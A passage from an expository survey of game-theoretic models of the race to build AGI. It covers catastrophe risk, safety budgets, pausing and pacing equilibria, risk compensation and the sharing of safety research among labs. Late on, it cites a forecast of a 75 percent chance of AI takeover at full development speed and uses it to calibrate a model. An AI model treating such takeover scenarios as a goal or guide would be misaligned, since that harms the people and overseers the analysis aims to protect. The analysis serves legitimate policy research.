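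Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only below a critical market size. In larger markets, the extra danger makes the expected value negative even for the firm that builds AGI, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account published by the University of Chicago's Harris School (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

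The ratio-form contest from the previous section, with only the winner's system able to cause a catastrophe, shows how such a cutoff can arise. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −4, so that enmity is 0.2. Decisiveness is 2:

| Firms | Catastrophe risk | Expected value of winning the race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 21.1% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 23.1% | −0.15 |
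| 5 | 24.2% | −0.21 |

The critical size lies between two and three firms. With five firms, each has an expected payoff of −0.82 from racing. If one drops out, the other four still race at a risk of 23.1 percent, and the firm that left has an expected payoff of −0.92. Each firm therefore does better by staying in, although all five would be better off if nobody built the system.

The Harris School suggests this may explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. A firm in this position would also welcome a rule that slowed everyone down. The explanation is plausible, but a firm whose leaders think the risk is small would invest just as eagerly, so the behaviour alone can't show that the industry is above the critical size.

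### When extra resources help

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, but more dangerous if the market is above it.

The reason probably resembles the one in Lee and Wilde's patent race, where a firm spends more when being in the race becomes less valuable. When every firm has more resources, the race ends sooner. If AGI is worth having, an earlier finish makes a place in the race more valuable, so each firm has more to lose from rushing and can put some of the new resources into safety. If AGI is on balance a bad outcome, an earlier finish brings the catastrophe closer, so waiting is less valuable and each firm has less to lose by hurrying.

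A limit on compute could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors, then giving the rest enough resources for both safety and speed. Jensen and colleagues find instead that the effect of cheaper compute on identical firms depends on the technology, through θ and α/β. A regulator that considers only the number of firms or only the technology could restrict compute when it should expand it.

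Some of the policies in the paper don't require changing anyone's resources. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may gain. In a ratio contest, competitors slow down because the slower firm is easier to beat and its safer system makes losing to it less dangerous. Rivals may not always respond this way, however. In Gan's model, they speed up after a small act of restraint by one lab if the prize is small relative to what every surviving lab keeps.

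The Harris School also reports that a public project prioritizing safety over speed could make private firms more cautious. Adding a competitor normally makes this race more dangerous, so the benefit depends on the public project staying cautious when it falls behind. That might be difficult for a government that started the project because it feared losing the race.

### Budgets that must be spent and budgets that firms choose

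If a firm must divide a fixed amount of compute between safety and speed, any compute it uses for safety is unavailable for speed. A firm that can buy more compute can increase safety without reducing its performance. It can also respond to a new competitor by buying more compute for both safety and speed.

To see how much this matters, both kinds of budget can be applied to the formulas of Jensen and colleagues. The next table uses the same example as before, with a price of 1 and only the winner able to cause a disaster. In the last column, five firms have to share the compute that two firms would have bought:

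| θ | Two firms | Five firms, each buying its own | Five firms sharing a fixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 12.3% | 11.6% |

Five firms are more dangerous than two under either kind of budget. At θ = 1, the share of the fixed pool that goes to performance rises from 60 to 70 percent. If the firms buy their own compute, five buy 56 percent more in total than two, but the split and the risk are the same as with the fixed pool.

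At other values of θ, dividing the pool has a second effect, because each of five firms gets less compute than each of two would. When θ is low, smaller budgets make it harder to reach a given level of safety, which adds to the danger. When θ is high, smaller budgets limit performance more than safety, which offsets part of the pressure from extra competitors. In this example, whether firms buy their compute or share a pool matters less than the number of firms.

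Which assumption fits better may depend on the length of time considered. Over a few months, chip factories have limited output, so one firm's purchases leave less for the others and a fixed pool is a reasonable approximation. Over several years, higher demand can lead to more factories. A newcomer may also bring money and chips that would otherwise have been used outside AI. Gan likewise lets each lab keep its own compute as others enter.

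Real developers also have a third use for their compute, serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a lab can take compute for safety from its customers, so that the opportunity cost is lost services rather than slower capability research. Whether this weakens the lab in the race depends on how much it needs the revenue from those customers to pay for its next system.

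Firms also divide their resources only once in Jensen's model and in Bueno de Mesquita's. Fudenberg and Koh therefore classify Bueno de Mesquita's model as a static game, as they do the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

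## Safety as waiting, 2025 to 2026

In the budget models, a developer can always increase safety by giving up something else. Several models from 2025 and 2026 remove that option by assuming that safety knowledge grows at its own pace, so a developer that wants a safer system has to wait for it. The safety tax in these models is the delay, during which a rival may get ahead.

### Launching before it is worthwhile

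Standard investment theory predicts that a firm facing great uncertainty will wait and learn before it commits. In *The Suicide Region* (December 2025), Tan asks why the United States and China are instead accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that AGI could fail catastrophically. Tan's model has two players, either of which can launch AGI at any moment.

After t years of safety research, the system is safe with probability

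s = 1 − exp[−λt],

where λ (lambda) is the safety learning rate. At λ = 0.2, s is 18 percent after one year, 63 percent after five and 86 percent after ten, so each year of waiting adds less than the one before.

Let V be the prize, I the cost of launching and D each player's loss from a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the player that launches first expects sV − (1 − s)D − I. The other player expects −(1 − s)D, because a disaster ruins it too. The disaster term is the same for both, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first beats going second whenever

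V > I/s,

however terrible the disaster would be. But a launch is better than no launch at all only if

V > [I + (1 − s)D]/s.

With I = 10, D = 100 and five years of research, these thresholds are 16 and 74. If the prize lies between them, both players try to launch first, although launching has a negative expected value even for the player that launches first.

The next table compares a lone developer with two rivals, for a prize of 100 and a discount rate of 5 percent a year:

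| Case | Lone developer waits | Its disaster risk | Two rivals wait | Their disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 12.0 years | 9% | 0.5 years | 90% |
| Disaster ten times as costly | 20.6 years | 2% | 0.5 years | 90% |
| Safety learning twice as fast | 7.5 years | 5% | 0.3 years | 90% |

A lone developer waits until another year of delay would lose more value than the added safety is worth. If two rivals both plan to launch after 12 years, either would do better by launching a day earlier, and the other would then prefer to launch a day before that. This continues until the expected prize, sV, barely covers the cost of launching, I, which happens when safety s = I/V, or 10 percent.

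The last row shows complete risk compensation. When safety research goes faster, the rivals reach 10 percent safety sooner, so they launch sooner at the same risk. A lone developer uses the faster research partly to launch more safely and partly to launch sooner.

### When the cost of a disaster matters after all

Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. But in the AGI race, holding back protects nobody if the rival launches an AGI anyway.

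The cancellation also depends on how far ahead of its rival a player must launch to be first. If an instant is enough, going first sacrifices no safety. But if the player must launch half a year before its rival's planned date, perhaps because the rival can see the preparations and respond, it gives up half a year of safety research, and the cost of a disaster affects its decision again. Ignoring discounting, the rivals in the starting example then stop undercutting each other when safety has fallen to about 18 percent, or about 54 percent if a disaster is ten times as costly.

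If a player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, a worse disaster makes it more eager to launch, because the gain from going first includes D multiplied by the difference in safety. In the starting example, a player that thinks its system is 63 percent safe and its rival's 53 percent gains 10 from this difference. That covers the whole cost of launching, so the player would launch even if the prize were worthless.

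For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race by warning everyone. If the warning only raises the players' estimate of D, the threshold for going first does not change. But a real accident might also lower their estimate of s, which would raise the threshold.

Tan proposes two remedies, liability and sharing the prize. A liability of 2D on whoever launches an unsafe system would make that player weigh both players' losses. The player would have to post the money in advance, because no court could collect it after a global catastrophe, but no player could post twice the cost of such a catastrophe. Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of going first. In the example, after five years of research, the loser would have to receive 44 percent of the prize for the players to wait as long as their joint interest requires.

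In the basic model, players can't speed up safety learning. Tan sketches an extension in which each player's safety spending k sets its learning rate, so that s = 1 − exp[−λ(k)t], with diminishing returns to spending. If both players spend the same, the race works as before, and the table suggests that their extra spending brings the launch forward without making it safer. If they spend different amounts, the bigger spender has the safer system and so another reason to go first. Tan leaves the full solution to companion work, so the model doesn't yet show how much players would choose to spend.

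### A safety threshold that rises by itself

A launch in Tan's model happens once and cannot be reversed, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of September 2026 can slow down, pause and start again. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development to let safety research and institutions catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without government intervention.

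At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. The hazard rate is zero until the more capable firm passes the threshold, and then may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. If that firm then pauses, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up.

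Development itself costs nothing. A firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

exp[αA₁ − βA₂],

where α is greater than β, so both firms earn more when both advance. A disaster ends all profits permanently.

A leader on the threshold can stay safe only by moving at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At g = 0.5, staying safe halves the leader's speed, as it does at v = 2 in Han and colleagues' model.

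The main example uses α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard rate of 0.9 above the threshold. If firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, one unit of time is 30 years. These values are only illustrative. The model also requires the discount rate to be above α − β, the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. This is an awkward assumption for a very fast-growing industry.

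A firm wants profits to grow quickly but loses everything in a disaster, so what matters is the growth rate of its profits minus the hazard rate:

| Behaviour | Profit growth of the leader | Hazard rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms race | α − β = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both pace | g(α − β) = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leader paces, rival races | gα − β = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both firms would rather pace together than race together. But if the rival will race regardless, the leader does better by racing too.

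These comparisons give the general result. If the hazard rate is h, pacing together beats racing together when h is above (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. Pacing beats racing against a rival that never slows down when h is above (1 − g)α, or 1. Fudenberg and Koh show what follows if firms' choices depend only on the current capabilities and threshold:

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and firms never keep pacing together.
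- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

If the hazard rate varies with distance, h is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable, the effective hazard.

### When firms pause

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. Whether the leader waits for it depends on what the leader expects afterwards. Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. Its expected payoffs, per unit of current profit, are:

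| Leader's choice | Rival's behaviour | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 0.345 |
| Paces until the rival catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.340 |
| Paces throughout | Races until level, then paces | 0.370 |

Slowing down leads to a small loss if done alone, but a larger gain if it is the first step towards joint pacing. The obstacle is a lack of trust more than conflicting interests.

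If two firms are level with each other but already above the threshold, they pause until the threshold catches up, provided they are close to it. In the example, they pause if they are less than 0.062 above it, a gap they would open in about an eighth of a unit of time by racing. If they are further above it, they race forever, because they would give up too much growth by pausing and remain exposed to disaster for too long. A call for a pause could therefore fail because it comes too late, even between firms that would have kept to a safe pace from the start.

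A large lead also makes the leader less willing to wait, because its profits don't grow while the rival catches up, and a rival that is further behind takes longer to do so. On the threshold, the leader paces if its lead is below about 0.29 and races forever if it is larger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead lets the leader take every precaution because it only has to win, whereas here the leader loses profit for as long as it holds back.

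### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

Both cutoffs contain 1 − g, so they fall as the threshold rises faster. With a constant hazard rate of 0.9, racing stops being an equilibrium once g is above 0.55. This suggests that enough investment in safety research will always end the race.

It may not if the hazard rises gradually from zero. Faster safety progress then also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous. Suppose the hazard rate equals the distance above the threshold multiplied by a slope of 3 or 6.4:

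| Safety speed g | Only racing below | No constant racing above | Effective hazard, slope 3 | Effective hazard, slope 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.031 |

With the steeper slope, constant racing stops being an equilibrium when g passes about 0.66. With a slope of 3, racing and pacing both remain equilibria even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can. If the other values in this example stay fixed, racing remains an equilibrium at every safety speed when the slope is 4 or less, and firms can't sustain pacing at any safety speed when it is 2 or less.

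Fudenberg and Koh still find that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. The surviving race also becomes less dangerous as g rises. At a slope of 3, racing for one unit of time carries a 53 percent risk of disaster at g = 0.5 and 1.5 percent at g = 0.99.

### Hidden progress and broken promises

Firms can also condition their behaviour on the past. For example, they might pace together until one speeds up, and then race forever. If the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing.

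The threat works less well if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh model a delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the system. A firm that cheats can build a lead before the rival responds. In the example, pacing survives a delay of up to 0.61 units of time at a hazard rate of 0.9, but only 0.09 units at a rate of 0.6. If firms discount at 10 percent a year, these delays are about 18 years and two and a half years. At hazard rates of 1 or more, pacing survives any delay.

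Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms only slightly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the firms, such as the nonprofit METR, could help by revealing internal progress. Their calculation may understate the damage from secrecy, because it treats a system as harmless until the firm deploys it.

Low risk can rule out cooperation, even when firms use threats based on past behaviour. If firms start tied on the threshold, perpetual racing is the only outcome when the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β) and the sum of the discount rate and the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). The second condition limits what firms could gain by taking turns at being ahead. In the example, the sum would have to exceed 5, but the discount rate is only 3, so the theorem doesn't apply.

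Firms can also cooperate in a way that is less safe than pacing. If the discount rate plus a constant hazard rate is below α, and racing and pacing are both equilibria, firms can do better than pacing by taking turns racing and waiting. Each firm keeps to the agreement, but together they accept some risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any date, for firms that start level on the threshold. The limit holds in every equilibrium if g is above one half and the discount rate is above α. A firm can guarantee itself a certain payoff by pausing, because this lets its rival wait for safety, and the rival has some reason to wait since a disaster would ruin the rival too. No equilibrium can be so dangerous that it leaves firms with less than this guaranteed payoff.

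The upper limit on risk can be too weak to exclude anything. With the main example's numbers and g just above one half, pausing guarantees a firm no more than the payoff from racing, so the limit equals the risk from racing at full speed, which is 59 percent within one unit of time. The limit can be lower only if pausing guarantees a firm more than racing does.

### Stopping for good

In Fudenberg and Koh's companion model from July 2026, a firm that stops cannot restart. The model assumes that the danger comes from developing a more advanced technology, not from having it, so stopping ends the risk at once. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, technology never advances beyond the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop too. It reaches at least the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

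In the example with a decisiveness of 1, these points come after 3.5 and 1.9 units of time, and the probability of a disaster by then is 78 percent and 44 percent, respectively. The race can therefore still be very dangerous, even though perfect information prevents it from going on forever.

If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race forever, because a firm that stops expects its rival to keep advancing for a long time before noticing. If each firm thinks it sufficiently likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can at first make an immediate stop harder to sustain, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

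### When self-interest supports a pause

The same problem of trust appears in Roussel and colleagues' race-or-pause game, published in May 2026. The states choose once, simultaneously, whether to pause or accept a 15 percent risk.

Which outcomes are stable depends on C, the loss from a catastrophe relative to a safe win worth 1. For bitter rivals (W = 1) and little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), their formulas give these ranges:

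| Leader's capability lead | Both race | Intermediate range | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both pause or both race | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: both pause or both race | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: leader pauses, laggard races | C above 3.6 |

Two equal states would therefore both benefit from a joint pause long before either would pause alone. If C is 5, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise. In this range, diplomacy and verification could lead both to pause without changing what either state wants.

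At a lead of 0.2, pausing alone is viable for the leader at a fairly low C. If the laggard then races, it wins 38 percent of the time, and the total risk of disaster is 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

A smaller advantage from winning makes a pause easier to sustain. If W falls to 0.7, equal states can sustain a joint pause once C reaches 0.8, and a pause is the only stable outcome when C is above 5.9. More uncertainty about who will win also lowers both thresholds. At σ = 0.2 and W = 1, the upper threshold falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

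Unlike in Tan's model, the cost of a disaster doesn't cancel out here, because a state that pauses makes its own victory safe and so changes the probability of a disaster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for two countries that choose between a baseline strategy and a faster, riskier one. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable if the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, although countries may still race.

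Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of C is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government puts C above the thresholds in the table. A government can fund a safety institute and still value winning more than avoiding a 15 percent risk.

### What a single choice leaves out

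Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real race has many moves. They expect that in a longer game a state would pause until the gain from more safety fell below the gain from getting ahead of its rival. In a one-shot game, a state can't switch between pausing and racing after seeing what its rival does, so it has to guess. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms respond to what they see, so a promise to slow down can depend on the other firm's behaviour.

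Risk also depends on how firms time their progress. In the main example, two firms that start level on the threshold can either pace for 0.2 units of time, or race for 0.1 units and then pause for 0.1 units while the threshold catches up. Both paths end with the same capability and safety at the same date, so a single safety level for the finished system would be identical in both cases. However, pacing carries no risk, while racing and then pausing carries a 16 percent risk of disaster along the way.

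The models of waiting also include safety progress made outside the race, for example in universities or governments. This work raises the threshold, so a firm that waits for the threshold to catch up gives up only time. In the subtractive model, a team that wants more safety must accept a lower score, even if it has no close rival. But Tan's basic model and Fudenberg and Koh's models both assume that a pause in development doesn't change the pace of safety work. If researchers need more advanced systems to study, or money from the firms that build them, a pause would slow safety progress too, and each month of waiting would add less safety.

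## Delay costs that fall as safety research accumulates, 2026

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, the safety threshold rises at a fixed rate without investment from the racing firms. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan instead lets developers use their own compute to build safety knowledge. Whatever a developer learns makes all its later systems less dangerous, so the delay needed to reach a given level of risk depends on how much safety work came before. Gan then models a race between labs and calculates how much of the benefit they would lose by going faster.

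### Safety knowledge as a stock

The race covers a takeoff period. Capability c runs from 0, when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute K doubles every six months. The lab puts a share x into capability research and a share z into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Capability grows at the rate

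dc/dt = φ(c) × √(xK),

where φ(c) is the research productivity of the lab's current model. It rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. With half of all compute in capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale takes only the last three. Halving x to 25 percent adds about four months. The delay is modest because of the square root, and because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each level.

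Safety knowledge S (a stock, not the safety level s) grows at the monthly rate

dS/dt = 0.086 × [1/2 + 1/2 × √(z/0.05)].

The first term in the brackets is learning that needs no dedicated compute. The knowledge then shrinks the danger:

hazard rate = [h(c) + k(c) × dc/dt] × exp[−S].

Here h(c) is the danger of having a system of capability c in use, and it builds up every month. The term k(c) is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. A lab that slows down spends more months exposed to h(c), but it knows more when it reaches each level of capability.

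The hazard halves whenever S rises by 0.69. How long that takes depends on the safety share:

| Share of compute in safety research | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.1 |
| 5% (the usual share) | 8.0 |
| 25% | 5.0 |
| 100% | 2.9 |

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses these numbers to calculate how long a lab would have to wait under a legal limit of roughly 1 percent a month on the hazard. With no safety knowledge, the most capable model would have a hazard about 57 times the limit, so the lab would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times. This would take 17 months if the lab started from nothing and put all its compute into safety. A lab that had already achieved three halvings would need about eight months.

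Waiting also becomes less of a disadvantage because compute keeps growing. A lab that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original 18-month schedule with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. It can use the difference for safety.

All of this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the 17 months would become 34. If a regulator allows at most a year of delay, the lab has 30 months in total, and no policy can meet the limit if productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed value. Safety knowledge must also carry over to later models, because a lab can't shorten a later delay by studying safety now if the methods that work on today's models fail on stronger ones.

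### What one more month is worth

H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp[−H]. If a lab slows down just enough to finish a month later, H changes by an amount Gan calls the value of a month, V (which no longer denotes the size of the prize).

At a research share of 50 percent, the extra knowledge from another month lowers H by 0.108, while the extra exposure raises it by 0.026. V is the difference, about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month, when calculated from unrounded figures. If the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, one month of delay lowers it to about 73 percent, a drop of about 2 percentage points rather than 8.3.

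Whether a lab accepts that month depends on what else the delay costs. Each of n labs has the payoff

exp[−H] × exp[−rT] × (B + Πq),

where T is its arrival date and r the discount rate. B is what every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, Π is an extra prize for the commercial leader, and q is the lab's chance of winning that prize. q comes from a difference-form contest on arrival dates with decisiveness m (κ in Gan's notation). Here H is the industry's hazard, and each lab produces 1/n of it.

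Suppose all labs are level and one of them considers arriving slightly earlier. For each month it saves, its payoff changes in three ways, as a proportion of the total:

- It gains r, because it receives the payoff sooner.
- It gains m(n − 1)π/n from better odds of winning, where π = Π/(Π + nB) is the prize's share of everything at stake.
- It loses V/n, because its own research produces only 1/n of the industry's hazard.

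The lab stops speeding up when the loss equals the two gains. Multiplying by n gives the racing hurdle:

V = nr + m(n − 1)π.

A rule that sets one research share for all labs has a much lower hurdle. If every lab arrives a month later, no lab's odds of winning change, and the labs together bear the whole hazard. The rule that maximises their joint payoff therefore stops at V = r.

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, m = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle breaks down as follows:

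| Part of the racing hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard that the lab imposes on its rivals | (n − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | m(n − 1)π | 7.50 |
| Total | nr + m(n − 1)π | 8.25 |

A racing lab therefore turns down any month of delay that lowers H by less than about 8.3 percent, whereas under the common rule a month is worthwhile if it lowers H by more than 0.25 percent. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and then chose m to make that an equilibrium, so the ratio of 33 between these thresholds is not evidence about real labs.

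### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The different hurdles lead to very different takeoff periods:

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
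| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Under the common rule, the labs almost stop developing new models. They still finish because their compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so the 0.06 percent that goes to research is eventually more compute than a full-speed lab used for research at the start. Few forecasters would rely on compute doubling every six months for nearly six years, especially when the industry has almost stopped developing new models. The row with a 12-month limit is more useful for policy because it allows for rivals outside the agreement.

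If one lab alone adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs.

The effects of the contest and the shared hazard are harder to separate because they multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight to the prize. Removing the contest cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the risk under the common rule. Keeping the contest but making each lab count all the hazard it creates cuts the risk to 33 percent. Averaging over both orders of removal, Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

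### How much safety the race gives back

Gan's model also quantifies risk compensation. As safety knowledge grows, less hazard remains for another month of delay to remove, so V drops below the racing hurdle and the labs speed up.

Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share and, separately, by making safety research more productive. The table compares the results with the risk if labs had kept their research share at 50 percent, which follows from the same formulas:

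| Change | New research share | Risk at the old research share | Risk after labs respond | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| Safety share 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Safety share 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 26% |
| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times as productive | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as productive | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

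Compensation therefore offsets between a quarter and a third of the gain. In the simple ratio contest discussed earlier, a safety insight had no effect on risk until the teams reached a performance boundary. Here, a fivefold increase in safety compute still lowers risk by 21 percentage points, but risk remains far above the 4 percent that the labs would reach with the same safety share and a common rule on speed.

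At a safety share of 25 percent, the labs put all their remaining compute into capability research and serve no customers. They would go faster still if they had more compute, so the limit lowers the estimate of compensation. But the model also leaves customers' payments out of the labs' payoffs, which raises the estimate. A real lab that needs revenue would probably stop well before turning away its last customer, and so would give back less of the safety gain.

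Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, external audits and board oversight of safety, but no limit on speed. If the audits led every lab to spend five times as much of its compute on safety, the model would predict the fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The model doesn't address whether audits would have that effect.

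### Inputs and breaking points

The model's main calibration targets come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. It gives a takeoff period of 1.5 years, a 75 percent chance of AI takeover at full speed and three leading companies "for the sake of example". It also includes a guess that strict risk assessments could reduce the chance of takeover to about 40 percent. Gan treats that 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause and works backwards to a figure of 0.086 for the productivity of safety research. Every result in the model therefore depends on applying a guess about risk assessments to a pause.

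Gan also fixes the share of compute that labs put into safety, so they choose only how much to put into capability research. If they could choose the safety share too, they would move all the compute that serves customers into safety, since serving customers earns them nothing in the model. So the model can show how labs respond to a safety requirement, but not how much safety work they would do without one.

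For some inputs, such as a full-speed takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of m makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. A shorter takeoff packs the same total danger into less time, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and delay helps less. With a nine-month takeoff, another month still adds about as much knowledge as before, but the danger from that month's exposure rises from 2.6 to 6.4 percent. A lab whose rivals choose 50 percent would then do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. If m stays at 0.075, all labs go as fast as possible.

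The fit also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, a month of delay lowers H by only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle from discounting and the shared hazard, so labs would pass the 50 percent mark without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which most respondents would presumably consider more dangerous, but someone who puts the full-speed risk in that range can't use this calibration.

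A full-speed risk of 25 percent is within the workable range, and Gan refits the model to it:

| | Full-speed risk 75% | Full-speed risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle, percent a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Racing hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Takeoff period under the common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
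| Contest's share of the gap, averaged over both orders | 65% | 44% |

Racing remains much more dangerous than the common rule, but the gap shrinks from 69 to 21 percentage points. The shared hazard now accounts for more of that gap than the contest does. A policy that only made the market less winner-take-all would therefore help less when the technology is less dangerous.

### Who pays for research that helps everyone

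If labs share their safety methods, one lab's research shortens the delay that safety work causes at every lab. The research is then a public good, and each lab has a reason to leave it to the others.

Suppose each of three labs would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and that reducing the remaining risk by one percent of its current level always costs 0.02. A lab acting for itself reduces the risk until it reaches 2 percent, where a further one percent reduction would lower its expected loss by only the 0.02 it costs. The labs acting together would continue to 0.67 percent, because each reduction benefits all three. Once any lab has brought the risk down to 2 percent, the other two, acting for themselves, have no reason to reduce it further. With ten labs, the remaining risk would be ten times what they would choose together.

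Even the labs' joint choice would be too risky for society, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm don't own an AI company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that AI harms often fall on third parties and are hard to trace to their source. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that safety research has high upfront costs and that an "AI Three Mile Island" could damage the whole industry's reputation, including that of its careful members.

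*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full value its investment creates. The firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete with one another. Tsoy's examples of harm include toxic output and misinformation, which customers can see. A lab can't expect the same commercial reward for preventing a catastrophe that nobody has experienced.

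### What happens when labs publish

If labs kept their safety methods secret, they would no longer be tempted to wait for others' discoveries, but each would have to repeat the same research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that exchanging alignment methods avoids this duplication and raises the minimum level of safety across the industry. Labs could also pool compute for safety tests, which would help smaller labs. They already pool some resources through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group with a fund for independent safety research. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law may be holding back closer cooperation and proposes legal protection for such cooperation.

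Sharing may also affect the race. In the subtractive model, a leader that gave its follower a safety technique became less safe itself. In Gan's model, publishing safety findings leaves the contest in place, so labs would still respond by speeding up. If every lab instead published its *capability* findings at once, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry closer to danger. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This is more a limiting case than a policy, because real releases come late and omit a great deal, and foreign rivals can read them too.

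A safety publication can also reveal how far a lab has got. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can warn others about a dangerous capability only after seeing evidence of it. The warning helps defenders prepare, but a rival may take it as a sign of progress and bring forward its own research. More advanced labs lose more from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying labs to report produces more warnings but also makes each more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a confidential channel to a narrower audience can reduce the rival's response.

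Safety research shared between governments could improve a rival's capabilities or expose sensitive information. These risks depend on what the parties share, so *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares them across four areas of safety research.

### Making every lab contribute

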